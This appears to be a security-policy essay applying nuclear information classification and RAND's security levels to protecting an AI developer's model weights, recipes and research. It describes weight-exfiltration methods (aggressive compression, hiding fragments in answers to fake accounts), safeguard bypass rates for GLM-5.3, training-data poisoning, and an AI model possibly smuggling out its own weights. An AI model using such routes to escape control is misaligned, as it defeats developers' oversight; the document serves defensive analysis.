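The revision will also consider *zero trust*, an approach in which a computer must prove it is entitled to each connection, even to a machine on the same network. This fits awkwardly with the present method, in which computers in the same zone trust one another. Adding checks inside the zones could combine the two approaches, but older control equipment may not support such checks.

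AI may be hard to use at the strictest levels for a different reason. The IAEA wants level 1 systems to be simple and predictable, and engineers must be able to test them against possible attacks. Many AI models are neither simple nor easy to test. A plant might find it easier to use one at a less strict level, for example to look for unusual patterns in readings that the reactor protection system has sent out through its diode.

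The plan is about AI that a plant might use in its own control systems and does not mention the theft of an AI model.

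## Classifying the information an AI developer holds

The easiest way to test the IAEA's identification and classification steps on AI is to apply them to an imaginary company. This company develops frontier models, which are among the most capable in the world. It has published the weights of an old model and has just finished training a much better one that nobody outside the company has used. The levels below are illustrative, not official, and another classifier could reasonably disagree with several of the choices.

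### Choosing the harm and the levels

The developer needs a substitute for the criterion "could compromise nuclear security". It could treat information as sensitive if a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could seriously harm the public. Such harm would include a criminal using a stolen model to break into hospital computers, but not a rival using the same model to win customers.

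The developer also needs its own list of functions in place of the power station's. These might be keeping its models from people who should not have them, finding out what the models can do, and stopping them from helping with dangerous requests. The measures for this last function, such as training a model to refuse, are the developer's *safeguards*.

The developer can keep the names Secret, Confidential and Restricted, but it needs a narrower test for Secret than the IAEA's very broad one. In this illustration, information is Secret if its compromise would greatly increase the chance of many deaths or of a long failure of an essential service, such as electricity. It is Confidential if the increase would be smaller or the harm more limited, and Restricted if the information would help only slightly. The levels refer to secrecy unless the table says otherwise. The "cluster" is the large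 group of linked chips on which the developer trains and stores its models.

| Information | If it leaks | If someone alters it | If staff can't get it | Provisional level | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights of the old model | Already public | Users may run a tampered copy | Nobody can check suspect copies against the original | None for secrecy; Restricted for integrity | Whether users check their copies |
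| Unreleased weights of the new model | Others can run it without the developer's controls | It may behave dangerously without anyone noticing | Testing and release stop | Secret | Nobody knows everything it can do |
| Copy of the new model without safeguards | A thief gets a model that rarely refuses | Tests give misleading results | Testers can't measure the model's full abilities | Secret | How much harder the safeguards make a thief's task |
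| Training recipe | A well-equipped group could build a similar model | The next model may have hidden faults | Training stalls | Confidential | Whether the danger is public or only commercial |
| A single algorithmic idea | Others can train slightly more cheaply | Engineers waste time on it | Training costs a little more | None, or Restricted | Others may find it independently |
| Dangerous-capability test results | Details may show attackers what to try | A dangerous model may look safe | Managers decide on release without them | None for a summary; up to Secret for details | How much detail the public needs |
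| Report of an unfixed safeguard weakness | Attackers can use it | Engineers fix the wrong thing | The weakness stays open | Confidential | Other companies' models may share it |
| Cluster security plan | Thieves learn the defences and where the weights are | Guards and engineers respond wrongly | Staff respond slowly to a break-in | Secret | How much contractors need to see |
| Safety research | Usually helps others make models safer | Others rely on false results | Others repeat known mistakes | Usually none | Some of it explains how to defeat safeguards |

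The published weights, like the power station's calibration table, mainly need protection against tampering. The developer can publish a *checksum*, a short code calculated from the file, so users can check whether their copy matches the original.

A thief might gain little by taking the copy without safeguards instead of the ordinary weights, even though the copy looks like the most dangerous item. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that people who have a model's weights can often easily reverse its refusal training. The copy still deserves its own entry, since a dishonest employee with permission to use it could get dangerous help without stealing anything.

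Some people also have good reasons to want a model that refuses less. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that the AI company Hugging Face asked leading models for help during a cyberattack. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the company used a Chinese model with published weights instead.

Test results can be split the same way as information about a guard force. A statement that a model can find software flaws helps an attacker little, but a transcript of it building a working attack could help a lot. AISI published the average success rates of the models it tested and how far they got in a simulated attack, which lets readers compare the models without showing them how to copy what the models did.

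A report of a safeguard weakness and the fix for it are both sensitive until the fix is in place. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) demonstrated this with Firefox, whose developer, Mozilla, publishes security fixes before they reach users. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, worked out the weaknesses from the fixes and used them to compromise six recent versions of Firefox. An AI developer that runs its model as an online service can install a fix for everyone before describing it, but it can't do this for weights that people have already downloaded.

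The developer may need to protect the cluster itself as well as the written plan. The IAEA's draft allows a state to classify equipment if people could learn sensitive information by looking at it, so the developer might ban photographs inside its server halls.

RAND's security levels for model weights grade defences by how capable an attacker they should be able to stop, while the classification levels in the table grade information by the harm a compromise would cause. The developer could use both, first classifying the new weights as Secret and then choosing how capable an attacker to prepare for.

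### Dangers that nobody has discovered yet

Engineers at the power station know enough about uranium to estimate how much radiation the worst accident would release, which puts a rough limit on the harm an attacker could do with the site security plan. The AI developer has no such estimate for its new model and has to test the model to find out what it can do.

The assumption that a new model is only slightly better than the last one would have been unreliable in April 2026. Two models released that month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

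Tests can also miss abilities. AISI did not try especially hard to get the best performance from the Chinese models it evaluated, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. When a model got stuck halfway through a simulated attack, AISI could not tell from the results alone whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep track of a long plan. A low score is therefore a weaker reason to lower a classification level than a high score is to raise one.

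The IAEA advises being conservative until information has been assigned a level, so the developer could treat every new frontier model as Secret from the start of training and lower the level only after testing. Raising the level won't help if someone discovers a dangerous ability after the weights are public. According to AISI, publishing the weights of a dangerous model creates a permanent risk, because people can keep copies and pass them on.

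An AI developer may also need to classify what its models discover. In November 2026, Anthropic's unreleased models found a new attack on *lattice-based encryption*, methods expected to withstand quantum computers. Knodel (2026) reports in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* that the company first shared the result privately with several cryptographers. Other researchers heard about it after a mid-November workshop, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). In the days before publication, people speculated that AI companies had found a way to make modern encryption useless.

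Anthropic published the work on 30 November. The fears proved unfounded because the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne objects in The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* that there was "little reason to keep it secret for so long".

He is right if Anthropic knew early on that the attack was harmless. But the company also tested whether it could extend the method to encryption that people actually use, and it isn't clear when those tests finished. A provisional Secret label would have been sensible while they were running. The rumours were much worse than the result, though, so a developer should probably release such a finding soon after checking it.

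Two days later, US security agencies took a more cautious view of the wider situation. They announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption systems in current use, but said these posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

### Commercial secrets and public dangers

The IAEA's exclusion of purely commercial information is fairly easy to apply at a nuclear power station, because commercial facts, such as the price of a reactor, are separate from security facts, such as the number of night guards. At an AI developer, one document can have both commercial and security value. A training recipe might save a rival a great deal of money, and might also help a hostile government build a model that can attack power grids.

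One practical test is whether the developer would still want to keep the information secret if it had no competitors. It would no longer need to hide its planned prices, but it would still hide its cluster security plan. Whether it would still hide a training recipe depends on what the resulting model can do. If the model is no more dangerous than those anyone can download, the recipe is only a commercial secret, however much it cost to develop.

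The same measure sometimes protects both sales and the public. A rival can train its own model on a better model's answers, a practice called *distillation*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes how Western developers make this harder by obscuring the reasoning their models produce before answering. This protects the developers' investment and may also slow the spread of dangerous abilities.

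The developer has a reason to describe its commercial secrets as dangerous, since that makes secrecy look responsible, and an equally good reason to play down the danger of a model it wants to sell. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which motive is behind a classification. @IT reports RedMonk's finding that the wait between a model's announcement and the publication of its weights has generally grown, and that the reason has been shifting from safety reviews to commercial judgment. Someone who doesn't profit from the developer's classifications should therefore check them.

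The developer can still keep its commercial secrets under a separate marking, such as "Commercial", so that staff continue to take "Secret" seriously.

### Computing power compared with fissile material

Someone who steals the design of a nuclear bomb also needs *fissile material*, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes. It is very difficult to make, and states guard it closely. Pakistan had to build an enrichment plant even with the centrifuge knowledge that Khan probably took from the Netherlands. Someone who steals model weights needs only suitable software and enough computing power to run them.

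Running a large model can take a lot of hardware. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights, according to Forkast (2026). If each one takes up a byte, they fill 2.8 terabytes. The best AI chips have very roughly 0.2 terabytes of memory each, so loading the model alone would take about 14 of them. @IT considers it unrealistic to run Kimi K3 on a local machine, and for a hobbyist that is surely right. But chips, unlike plutonium, can be rented by the hour, so a company or a well-funded criminal group could get that many.

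Using a model can be cheap once it is running. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI based these estimates on the developers' advertised prices but ran the models through other suppliers, so the actual costs may have differed. The Firefox attack that Ament and colleagues tested needed about $1,000 of computing power.

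Computing power has more effect on the scale of an attack. With 14 chips, a thief could work on a few targets at a time but probably not on thousands. It matters even more for training. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, after the United States tightened its rules on renting them to Chinese companies. A training recipe therefore resembles a centrifuge drawing more than model weights do, because a thief also needs a huge cluster to use it. This is the main reason the table puts the recipe one level below the new weights.

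Some kinds of harm need more than a running model. @IT mentions the argument that biological and nuclear weapons are much harder to make in practice than software attacks. A thief who gets advice on growing a pathogen from a stolen model still needs materials, a laboratory and some skill, which gives the authorities more chances to intervene. For a cyberattack, the thief may need little besides the model. If a model is dangerous because it can hack, computing power is therefore a much weaker barrier than fissile material. The barriers are stronger if the danger is biological, but the developer should be slow to lower the classification level for that reason, because the possible harm is also greater.

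### How quickly open models catch up

Stealing a model is much less useful once anyone can download an equally capable one. Researchers therefore measure how far *open-weight* models, whose weights are public, lag behind *closed* models, whose developers keep the weights private.

In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. They compared models on an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. For example, if the best open-weight model on 1 March was about as good as the best closed model of the previous 1 November, the lag on 1 March was four months.

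This definition of catching up is generous. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and an open-weight model needed to beat the closed one in only 5% of these recalculations. When the open-weight model needed a higher score outright, the average lag grew to six months. Epoch AI also warns that its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests and companies don't always release their best models.

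AISI tested only hacking. It gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and several longer simulated attacks. One simulated attack has 32 steps on a company network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the long attacks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

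The evidence from the long attacks is weaker, because AISI has fewer of them. The simulated networks also have no defenders trying to stop the intruder. GLM-5.2 matched models from before the April jump in hacking ability, so its results cannot show how soon an open-weight model would repeat that jump.

Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different things. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind in overall ability, while AISI found it five months behind on short hacking tasks. CAISI later judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking.

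In the latest figures, from 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*) calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. He counts from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score, so the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released a month earlier.

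A model can be further behind in one dangerous skill than its general score indicates. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. However, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. Forkast reports that it scored 32% on one test of attacking known flaws in browser software, while leading American models averaged 76.2%.

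The imaginary developer might assume a lag of three to nine months for planning. The nine-month figure comes from Tom's Hardware, which suggests that Chinese models could fall that far behind if chips become scarcer and distillation harder. The lag would also grow if companies stopped publishing weights, and @IT notes that Meta has switched from open-weight models to a closed one.

The lag is usually measured from a closed model's release, but the developer has to protect the weights from the time they exist. If it tests a new model for three months before releasing it, and open-weight models catch up six months after the release, the weights need protection for nine months.

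### What a short lag changes

A short lag is mainly a reason to keep some secrets for less time, and only sometimes a reason to protect them less strictly. When an open-weight model matches the developer's new model, including in its dangerous abilities, the developer can lower the classification level of its own weights, because a thief would gain little that wasn't already available. The algorithmic idea may lose its value even sooner. For both, the developer could set the IAEA's recommended default review at three months rather than several years. The training recipe needs more care because parts of it may also help someone build the next model.

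A few months can make a large difference while the new model is still ahead. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it gave access mainly to trusted defenders so that they could find weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post for Anthropic, that the defenders found more than 10,000 weaknesses in critical software.

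GLM-5.3 came out in August, four months after Mythos Preview, and could also build complete cyberattacks by itself. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so independent tests would be stronger evidence of how similar the two models are. But if someone had stolen Mythos Preview in its first week, attackers would have had it while most of those 10,000 weaknesses were still unfixed. That is a good reason to classify such a model as Secret even if the secret will last only a few months.

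The cluster security plan stays sensitive even when other companies publish better models, because a thief can use it until the developer changes its locks, guards and computer defences. By then the cluster may have held several generations of models, each more advanced when new than anything the public could download.

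## Protecting model weights

The imaginary AI developer has classified its new model's weights as Secret and now has to decide how to guard them. The usual scale for this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) based on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists. RAND counts at least one past case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably. It cites the leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in 2024.

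### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts hacking operations into five categories by skill and resources, and defines a security level (SL) for each category as the protection a system needs to stop those operations. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of an added measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | Multifactor login |
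| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the few most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for copies in production use |

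SL1, which protects against hobbyists, is the lowest security level, whereas level 1 is the strictest of the IAEA's computer security levels. A security engineer who moves from a nuclear power station to an AI developer could therefore ask for the wrong level. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels add to the confusion, because "ASL-3" is not the same as SL3.

RAND lists 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine groups. They include exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, bribing staff, getting a spy hired, picking up the signals that electronic equipment gives off, and breaking in with weapons. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts scored how feasible each route was for each category of attacker, and judged that eight were probably out of reach for the three weaker categories but not for states. A company that has only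 dealt with criminals may therefore have no defence against those eight. Money spent on blocking one route also does little to block the others, so a developer with excellent software security could still lose its weights to a bribed administrator.

The lower levels are better supported than the upper ones, because RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND itself thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

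Later work has extended this scale without replacing it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft standard, and covers only measures that need years of preparation, such as special buildings and chips. It describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes an American national programme with the same goal. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the 2024 method to the ideas behind the models.

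### Nuclear measures applied to weights

**Zones** carry over well. In the draft standard, the developer's most sensitive work takes place on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network are smaller "weight enclaves", which hold only the machines that need the weights, for example to train or run the model. Only tested and digitally signed programs may run there. Because this stops researchers from quickly trying out new code, Thiergart and colleagues leave experiments that don't need the weights outside the enclave, where the rules are looser. The power station made the same compromise when it kept the canteen till out of the zone with the door controllers.

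**Controlled data flows** are harder to apply to model weights. The station's document server can accept files and never send any to less secure systems, but a model has to send out responses to be useful, so the developer can't block outbound data entirely and has to limit the amount instead.

**Two-person approval** should be combined with a delay. For SL3, RAND wants several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy of the weights, and it limits the number of people able to make one to 20. At least two people must also approve changes to sensitive code. But an attacker who has taken over two employees' computers can propose a change from one and approve it from the other while both owners are asleep. At SL4, RAND therefore requires a wait of at least 24 hours before a change to the software that controls access to the weights takes effect. A nuclear plant could use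 the same delay for changes to its access rules.

**Access logs** can be protected with the data diodes that nuclear plants use, almost unchanged. RAND suggests sending the logs through a diode to a separate network, so that an intruder can't delete the evidence. It also suggests leaving fake weights on a server that no employee has reason to open, with an alarm that goes off if anyone does. RAND acknowledges that many experts think such traps don't work.

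**Physical protection** carries over most easily because it works the same way whatever is being protected. Thiergart and colleagues borrow from the American rules for rooms where officials read secret intelligence. The rooms have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding keeps in the faint radio signals that computers emit. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

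**Supplier control** is where the developer is worst off. An infected technician's laptop is a risk to both the power station and the developer, but the developer also depends on extremely complicated chips. Someone who altered them in the factory could install a hidden way around every other defence. Under the draft standard, developers should test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery and put two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites. RAND thinks that popular machine-learning software would also probably fail a strict security review, because each program relies on code from so many other people.

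### How long it takes to copy a model

Limiting outgoing data can help protect weights because they are much larger than the answers a model produces. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second could send that file in about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it would take about 9.3 days.

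A thief doesn't have to send the whole file, though. RAND advises developers to assume that half a byte (four bits) per parameter is enough, since models still perform decently at that size. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed one small open model to little more than one bit per parameter, then repaired the damage with some extra training, after which the model had lost very little accuracy. Because such repair costs far less than training a model from scratch, a thief can compress weights more than is usual in ordinary compression, which has to leave a model that runs quickly.

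The table shows how this affects the transfer time. The last row uses RAND's example limit for SL4, which allows data equal to at most 5% of the weights' size to leave in a year.

| Speed limit | One byte per parameter | Half a byte | One bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours |
| 5% of the weights per year (about 13 kilobits per second) | 20 years | 10 years | 2.5 years |

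Slowing a thief down helps mainly because it gives the developer time to notice. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance were 5%, the thief would get through a 9.3-day transfer unnoticed 62% of the time, and a 28-hour transfer 94% of the time. A limit of 10 megabits per second is therefore a weak defence against someone who compresses well. The strictest limit is still a good defence, because a thief could not expect to stay hidden for 2.5 years, and the model would probably be obsolete by then.

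It isn't clear how far a frontier model can be compressed. Brown and colleagues ran their main tests on small open models but found signs that larger ones compress better, which would help a thief. RAND suggests assuming that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file. The factor of ten was a guess in 2024, and it now looks sensible and perhaps too low.

A thief can also get around the limit by splitting the file. Brown and colleagues model an attack in which a thief who has already broken into the server opens many fake customer accounts and hides a small part of the weights in the answers sent to each one. How long this takes depends on the number of accounts, the amount of data the service sends to each user and the share of that data that can carry hidden content. A service that sends images or video lets the thief hide much more than one that sends text.

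The thief can also split the work between sites. RAND's SL4 limit applies to all the connections of one protected installation added together. If the developer ran the model at 100 installations, each with its own 5% allowance, an intruder who controlled all of them could take a different piece from each and have the whole terabyte in about ten weeks. The installations would presumably run the same software and have the same flaws, so breaking into all of them would be easier than it sounds. The developer should therefore set one combined limit for all copies of the weights.

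A network limit doesn't stop an employee from copying weights onto a memory card, and one the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. RAND therefore recommends keeping phones and storage devices away from the weights. At SL5, it also limits the data leaving the isolated network in any form to 50 gigabytes a month, after review by several people. The one-bit copy in the table is 125 gigabytes, so it could still leave in three monthly batches if the reviewers didn't recognise it.

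Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility of another kind of insider, an AI model that tries to smuggle out its own weights. They expect most defences against foreign states to help against this threat too, and leave measures specific to such models to a later version of the standard.

### A model in use can't stay in a safe

A power station's security plan is a small file that a few people read now and then, so the station can keep it in a safe with little inconvenience. A popular model's weights, by contrast, have to be in memory on every group of chips that answers customers' questions. There may be many of these groups, often in a cloud company's buildings.

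A speed limit strict enough to delay a thief for years would also delay nearly all customers. An answer of 500 words is about 3,000 bytes, so at 10 megabits per second an installation could send roughly 400 such answers every second, which is enough for a real business. Under RAND's 5% limit, it could send only about one every two seconds.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some called it extremely useful and said it would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and impossible to introduce without severely harming that work. The arithmetic suggests that the answer depends on the installation. A very low limit could work on a machine that 50 researchers use to study a model, because they mostly need to take away a few numbers and graphs, but it would not work for a public chatbot.

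Thiergart and colleagues mostly avoid the problem. Their isolated network is for developing, training and using models inside the company, and no part of it is open to the public. They expect the most valuable use of future models to be the developer's own automated research, which would make serving customers less important. RAND similarly exempts production copies from complete isolation and says that serving customers at SL5 would need more research.

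A thief will go for the least protected copy of the weights. If a developer guards them well in its research building but also keeps a copy on an SL2 server elsewhere, the weights have only SL2 protection. A developer that aims for SL5 may therefore have to keep its most dangerous model for internal use and sell a weaker one, at least for the first few months, when secrecy is most valuable.

Isolation also causes problems inside the company. The draft standard requires each enclave to be in a single building and bans network connections between enclaves. Data too large to send under the speed limit has to travel on encrypted drives. These rules might make it impossible to train one model across several sites that constantly exchange data. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could exchange their results once a day by courier, but they list the problem as unsolved.

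RAND doubts that a standard cloud service could meet even the SL4 requirements, because the developer's machines would need at least a dedicated room.

### Computing on protected hardware

Encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent over a cable, but chips have to decrypt them to use them in calculations. Whoever controls the machine might then be able to copy them.

*Confidential computing* is meant to close this gap. The chip has a sealed area, known as a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the computer can't read. The weights arrive encrypted. Before the developer hands over the key, the chip sends a signed statement that proves which chip it is and what software it is running. It then decrypts the weights inside the sealed area, does the calculation there and releases only the answer. If this worked perfectly, a cloud company could run the model for years without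 being able to copy it, which would solve much of the problem described in the previous section.

RAND found overwhelming agreement among its experts that this was the right next step, though the technology was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Under RAND's conditions, the key must never leave the sealed area, and any program allowed inside must be checked in advance and unable to output the weights or the key. The hardware must also withstand physical attack, which RAND said the graphics chips of the time did not.

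Two years later that condition was still a problem. According to Thiergart and colleagues, manufacturers don't promise to stop physical attacks. That matters because developers most want confidential computing when the machine is in someone else's building, where whoever runs the building has full physical access to it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also rely on a protected area in the ordinary processor next to them to isolate their memory and check their code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights.

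The other gap is that each program the chip accepts may be harmless, but an attacker might combine several to get the weights out. For example, one permitted operation could copy some numbers into a working area, and another could send them from there to a user as if they were an answer. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, in which the chip checks the order of its tasks as well as each task, without relying on the ordinary processor to be secure. Alternatively, the developer could join operations into larger programs and verify that those leak nothing, alone or in combination. This is a lot of work, but the developer wouldn't have to wait for the chip makers.

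*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes hardware built specifically to protect weights, for settings such as national security where today's sealed areas are not good enough. New security features take years to reach a chip, so developers have to ask for them long before they need them.

For now, confidential computing seems worth using against a remote hacker or a curious employee of the cloud company. It doesn't replace guards, because a state that can get someone into the server room may be able to defeat the protection by opening the machine.

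### What developers say they have done

Anthropic has published more detail than most. In 2024 it described the controls it planned for ASL-3, many of which it said were already in place. Under the plan, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), employees get access to weights only for a limited time and with the fewest permissions they need. They must give a reason, use a hardware login device and get a colleague's approval. The plan also includes fake weights as traps and research tools that don't touch the real weights directly. In its later report on ASL-3, Anthropic lists limits on outgoing data and two-party authorisation among the improvements it has made.

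The company aims these measures at non-state attackers. Its standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and in May 2025 the company extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so ASL-3 appears to offer less protection than SL3, despite the similar name.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends roughly SL4 security for the whole industry once models can do the work of scarce experts in designing new chemical or biological weapons, or can fully automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own, because rivals with weaker protection might then set the pace of AI development. That argument makes more sense for delaying a release than for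 securing weights, because the theft of Anthropic's weights is just as harmful whatever its rivals do. But strict security slows research, and a company that fell far behind would eventually have no frontier weights to protect.

Google DeepMind has used RAND's scale more directly. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND level for each dangerous ability, from SL2 up to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Recommending a level does not mean that the company's servers meet it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires security controls for any model that it rates "High" for a dangerous ability, and lists the kinds of control, including access limits and outside audits.

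All of these are the companies' own accounts. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the independent research organisation GovAI, helps clarify what Anthropic has promised, but reading a policy can't show whether the security works. To test that, RAND recommends hiring an elite outside team, giving it the system's design, its code and an employee's login, and paying it enough to attempt complicated attacks. Anthropic's 2024 plan includes outside testers. A detailed report of their findings would help a thief, but a developer could still publish who did the test, which level of attacker they imitated and whether they got the weights, and keep the method Secret until it had fixed the flaws. Sellafield Ltd's missing tests came to light because a regulator was entitled to ask for them. Whether anyone can demand the same of an AI developer depends on local law.

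### Distillation

A rival can get part of a model's value through distillation, which requires access to the model's answers but not its weights. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack routes, although the attacker may be just a customer who breaks the terms of service.

Limiting data transfer speeds doesn't help here, because the answers are small and the developer intends to send them. Ten million answers of 500 words come to about 30 gigabytes, which a 10-megabit-per-second connection can send in under seven hours.

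In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting millions of Claude's answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Critics replied that Anthropic had trained its own models on other people's writing without permission. This is a fair point about double standards, but it doesn't affect whether the accusation is true. The best evidence is in Anthropic's account records, which outsiders can't inspect, and Anthropic competes with all three companies.

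The loss is also smaller than in a theft. Brown and colleagues note that models made by distillation usually perform much worse than the original. The rival can imitate only what its questions covered, and it still needs the computing power to train its own model. Anyone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities, including any that the developer hasn't discovered. For the imaginary developer, distillation is therefore mostly a commercial problem, unless the questions focus on something dangerous, such as how to break into computers.

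RAND's main defence is to look for suspicious patterns and suspend the accounts responsible. It advises developers to look at all users together as well as individually, because an attacker can spread questions across so many accounts that none stands out. Detection will never be precise, because a company that asks a model to summarise a million legal documents looks a lot like one that is collecting training data. RAND's SL4 measures also include small random changes to the model's output, which make the output slightly less useful to an imitator, hopefully without making it less useful to anyone else.

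Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, to keep outgoing data under the speed limit. Developers already obscure reasoning to hinder distillation, so removing it would serve both purposes.

### Tampering with weights

RAND's 2024 report covers only theft. It says that the integrity and availability of models also matter, but leaves them to other work. For some models, they may matter more than secrecy. Unlike a stolen model, which is dangerous when the thief uses it, an altered model is dangerous when its owner uses it, because the owner still trusts it.

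If an attacker changed the weights of a model that reviews programs for security flaws so that it overlooked one kind of flaw, the developer's staff would see nothing unusual and would keep relying on it, because the model would still find every other flaw. The IAEA ranks this kind of hidden tampering as the worst outcome.

If the attacker alters the finished file, the developer can detect it quite easily by calculating a checksum when training ends, storing it where the attacker can't reach it, and comparing it with a new checksum of the file each time the model starts. The power station would check its calibration table the same way. RAND recommends similar comparisons with a trusted copy for the software that guards the weights.

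A checksum cannot detect tampering that happened before it was computed. If an attacker slips harmful examples into the training data or changes the training program, the developer's own process will produce the compromised weights. Their checksum will match, and there may be no clean copy to compare them with.

To keep out bad data, Thiergart and colleagues first put everything from outside, including text, images and code, into a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens it there, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no known detection method is good enough against a skilled attacker. A gateway at the power station can reject a temperature outside the possible range, but no such range exists for a sentence. A single harmful example may look ordinary and have its effect only when combined with thousands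 of others.

The other approach is to watch the people and programs that do the training. Anthropic says it will keep central logs of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, such as training data that doesn't fit the company's published principles for its models. It also recommends that, once models can automate AI research, developers guard against unauthorised changes by any insider, including the chief executive. However, the AI searching the logs may be closely related to the model under suspicion, and if someone has tampered with both, the search may find nothing. It would be safer to do at least part of the search with a model from before the suspected tampering or from another company.

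Measures against theft can also endanger the availability of model weights. At SL5, RAND recommends having no backup method for recovering the encryption keys, because a thief could use it too. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that chips might erase their secrets when they detect tampering. If a key were lost or a chip raised a false alarm, the developer could lose a model that took months to train. To guard against this, the developer would need a second protected copy with a separate key, which would give a thief a second target.

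## Protecting training recipes and unpublished AI research

Under RAND's strictest example limit on outgoing data, stealing a one-terabyte copy of the imaginary developer's weights would take about 20 years. The same limit would hardly delay the theft of the training recipe. A 100-page recipe would take up about 300,000 bytes as text, which could be sent out in about three minutes.

An employee might be able to leak a training recipe without using a network, because a person can remember the most useful parts. Even a fragment of a recipe can be valuable, whereas half a file of weights is close to useless. A rival who hears that a promising method failed at full scale can skip an expensive experiment, and the employee who mentioned the failure over dinner may not think of it as a secret.

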